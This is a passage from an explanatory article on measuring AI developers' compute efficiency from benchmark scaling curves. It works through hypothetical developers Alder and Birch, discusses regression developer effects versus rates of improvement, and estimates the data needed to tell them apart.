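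Developer effects also depend on the benchmark. Models with only pre-training come close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but fall well short of it in mathematics and instruction following. A developer effect measured on MMLU-Pro therefore mostly reflects pre-training and would largely miss a company's strength in post-training.

When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, compute's share at the frontier was slightly lower, at 73 to 75 percent, and developers mattered somewhat more. Shared progress was 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold rather than 41-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers had made a special effort in mathematics.

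An analyst could also use the curve to judge a single model. If Alder trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and it scored 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, Alder would have done better than nearly all open-weight developers do with that compute. Judging one model avoids averaging a company's best work with its experiments. It still requires knowing the compute, and one model above the curve may be a fluke, since about one in fifty will score above it anyway. Zhang and colleagues add that the true limit could be higher than their curve if the data contain too few models from an unusually good developer. This is a real possibility because the data mostly lack the leading closed models.

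### From a level to a rate

Even a perfectly measured developer effect would not show who is improving faster, because it is one number for the whole period. Suppose Alder and Birch each release one model a year with these efficiencies:

| | First year | Second year | Third year | Developer's compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Birch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The regression averages the logarithms and gives both developers a factor of 4, although Alder's efficiency doubles every year and Birch's doesn't change. Alder's improvement ends up in its residuals, as factors of 0.5, 1 and 2. Mertens and colleagues say they have too few observations to let developer effects change over time, and acknowledge that the residuals capture such changes.

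They checked whether companies' release dates had distorted the developer effects. A developer that released most of its models late in a long period could get credit for progress that everyone had made by then. They replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth curve over months, and the effects stayed much the same. Adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the main developers also gave similar results. These checks make it less likely that the effects come from how the regression was set up, but the effects still measure differences in score level rather than in rate of improvement.

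To measure a rate, the equation needs another term for each developer:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ compute + period effect + developer effect + *g* × years + model residual

Here *g* is how much faster or slower than the field the developer improves at a given amount of compute. The developer's efficiency changes by a factor of 10^(*g* / 0.789) a year relative to everyone else's. Estimating *g* takes far more data than estimating an average. Distinguishing a developer whose efficiency doubles every year from one whose efficiency quadruples would take about 100 separately trained models from each over two years, if models scatter around their developer's trend as widely as the residuals in the study. If the compute figures could also be wrong by a factor of ten, it would take about 200.

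Improving the data would help more than collecting more of it. Much of the scatter comes from comparing specialised models with general ones and small experiments with main products. If an analyst restricted the comparison to similar models with known compute, and cut the typical scatter from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.5, about eight models from each developer would be enough.

For each of those models, the analyst would need to know how much compute was used in pre-training and post-training, and how much was used to train any larger model that supplied training data or served as a teacher. The analyst would also need to know which models share a base, when each finished training, and how it scored on the same benchmarks under the same harness. The benchmarks could not be too hard for the first model or too easy for the last.

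The models should also come in at least two sizes at each date. Suppose that over a year, Alder's new methods make a 10²³ FLOP model twice as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP model six times as efficient, while Birch's make both three times as efficient. Birch is improving faster at the smaller scale and Alder at the larger one, which is the scale that matters for Alder's leading products. An analyst who compared the developers at only one size would find only one of these results.

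Developers probably already have much of this data. Zhang and colleagues note that reports on frontier models describe using small training runs to forecast the results of large ones. A company that repeats such runs each year with its latest methods can compare each year's methods at equal compute, without relying on the handful of models it releases. Outsiders would need the compute and scores from those runs, and companies have little reason to publish either.
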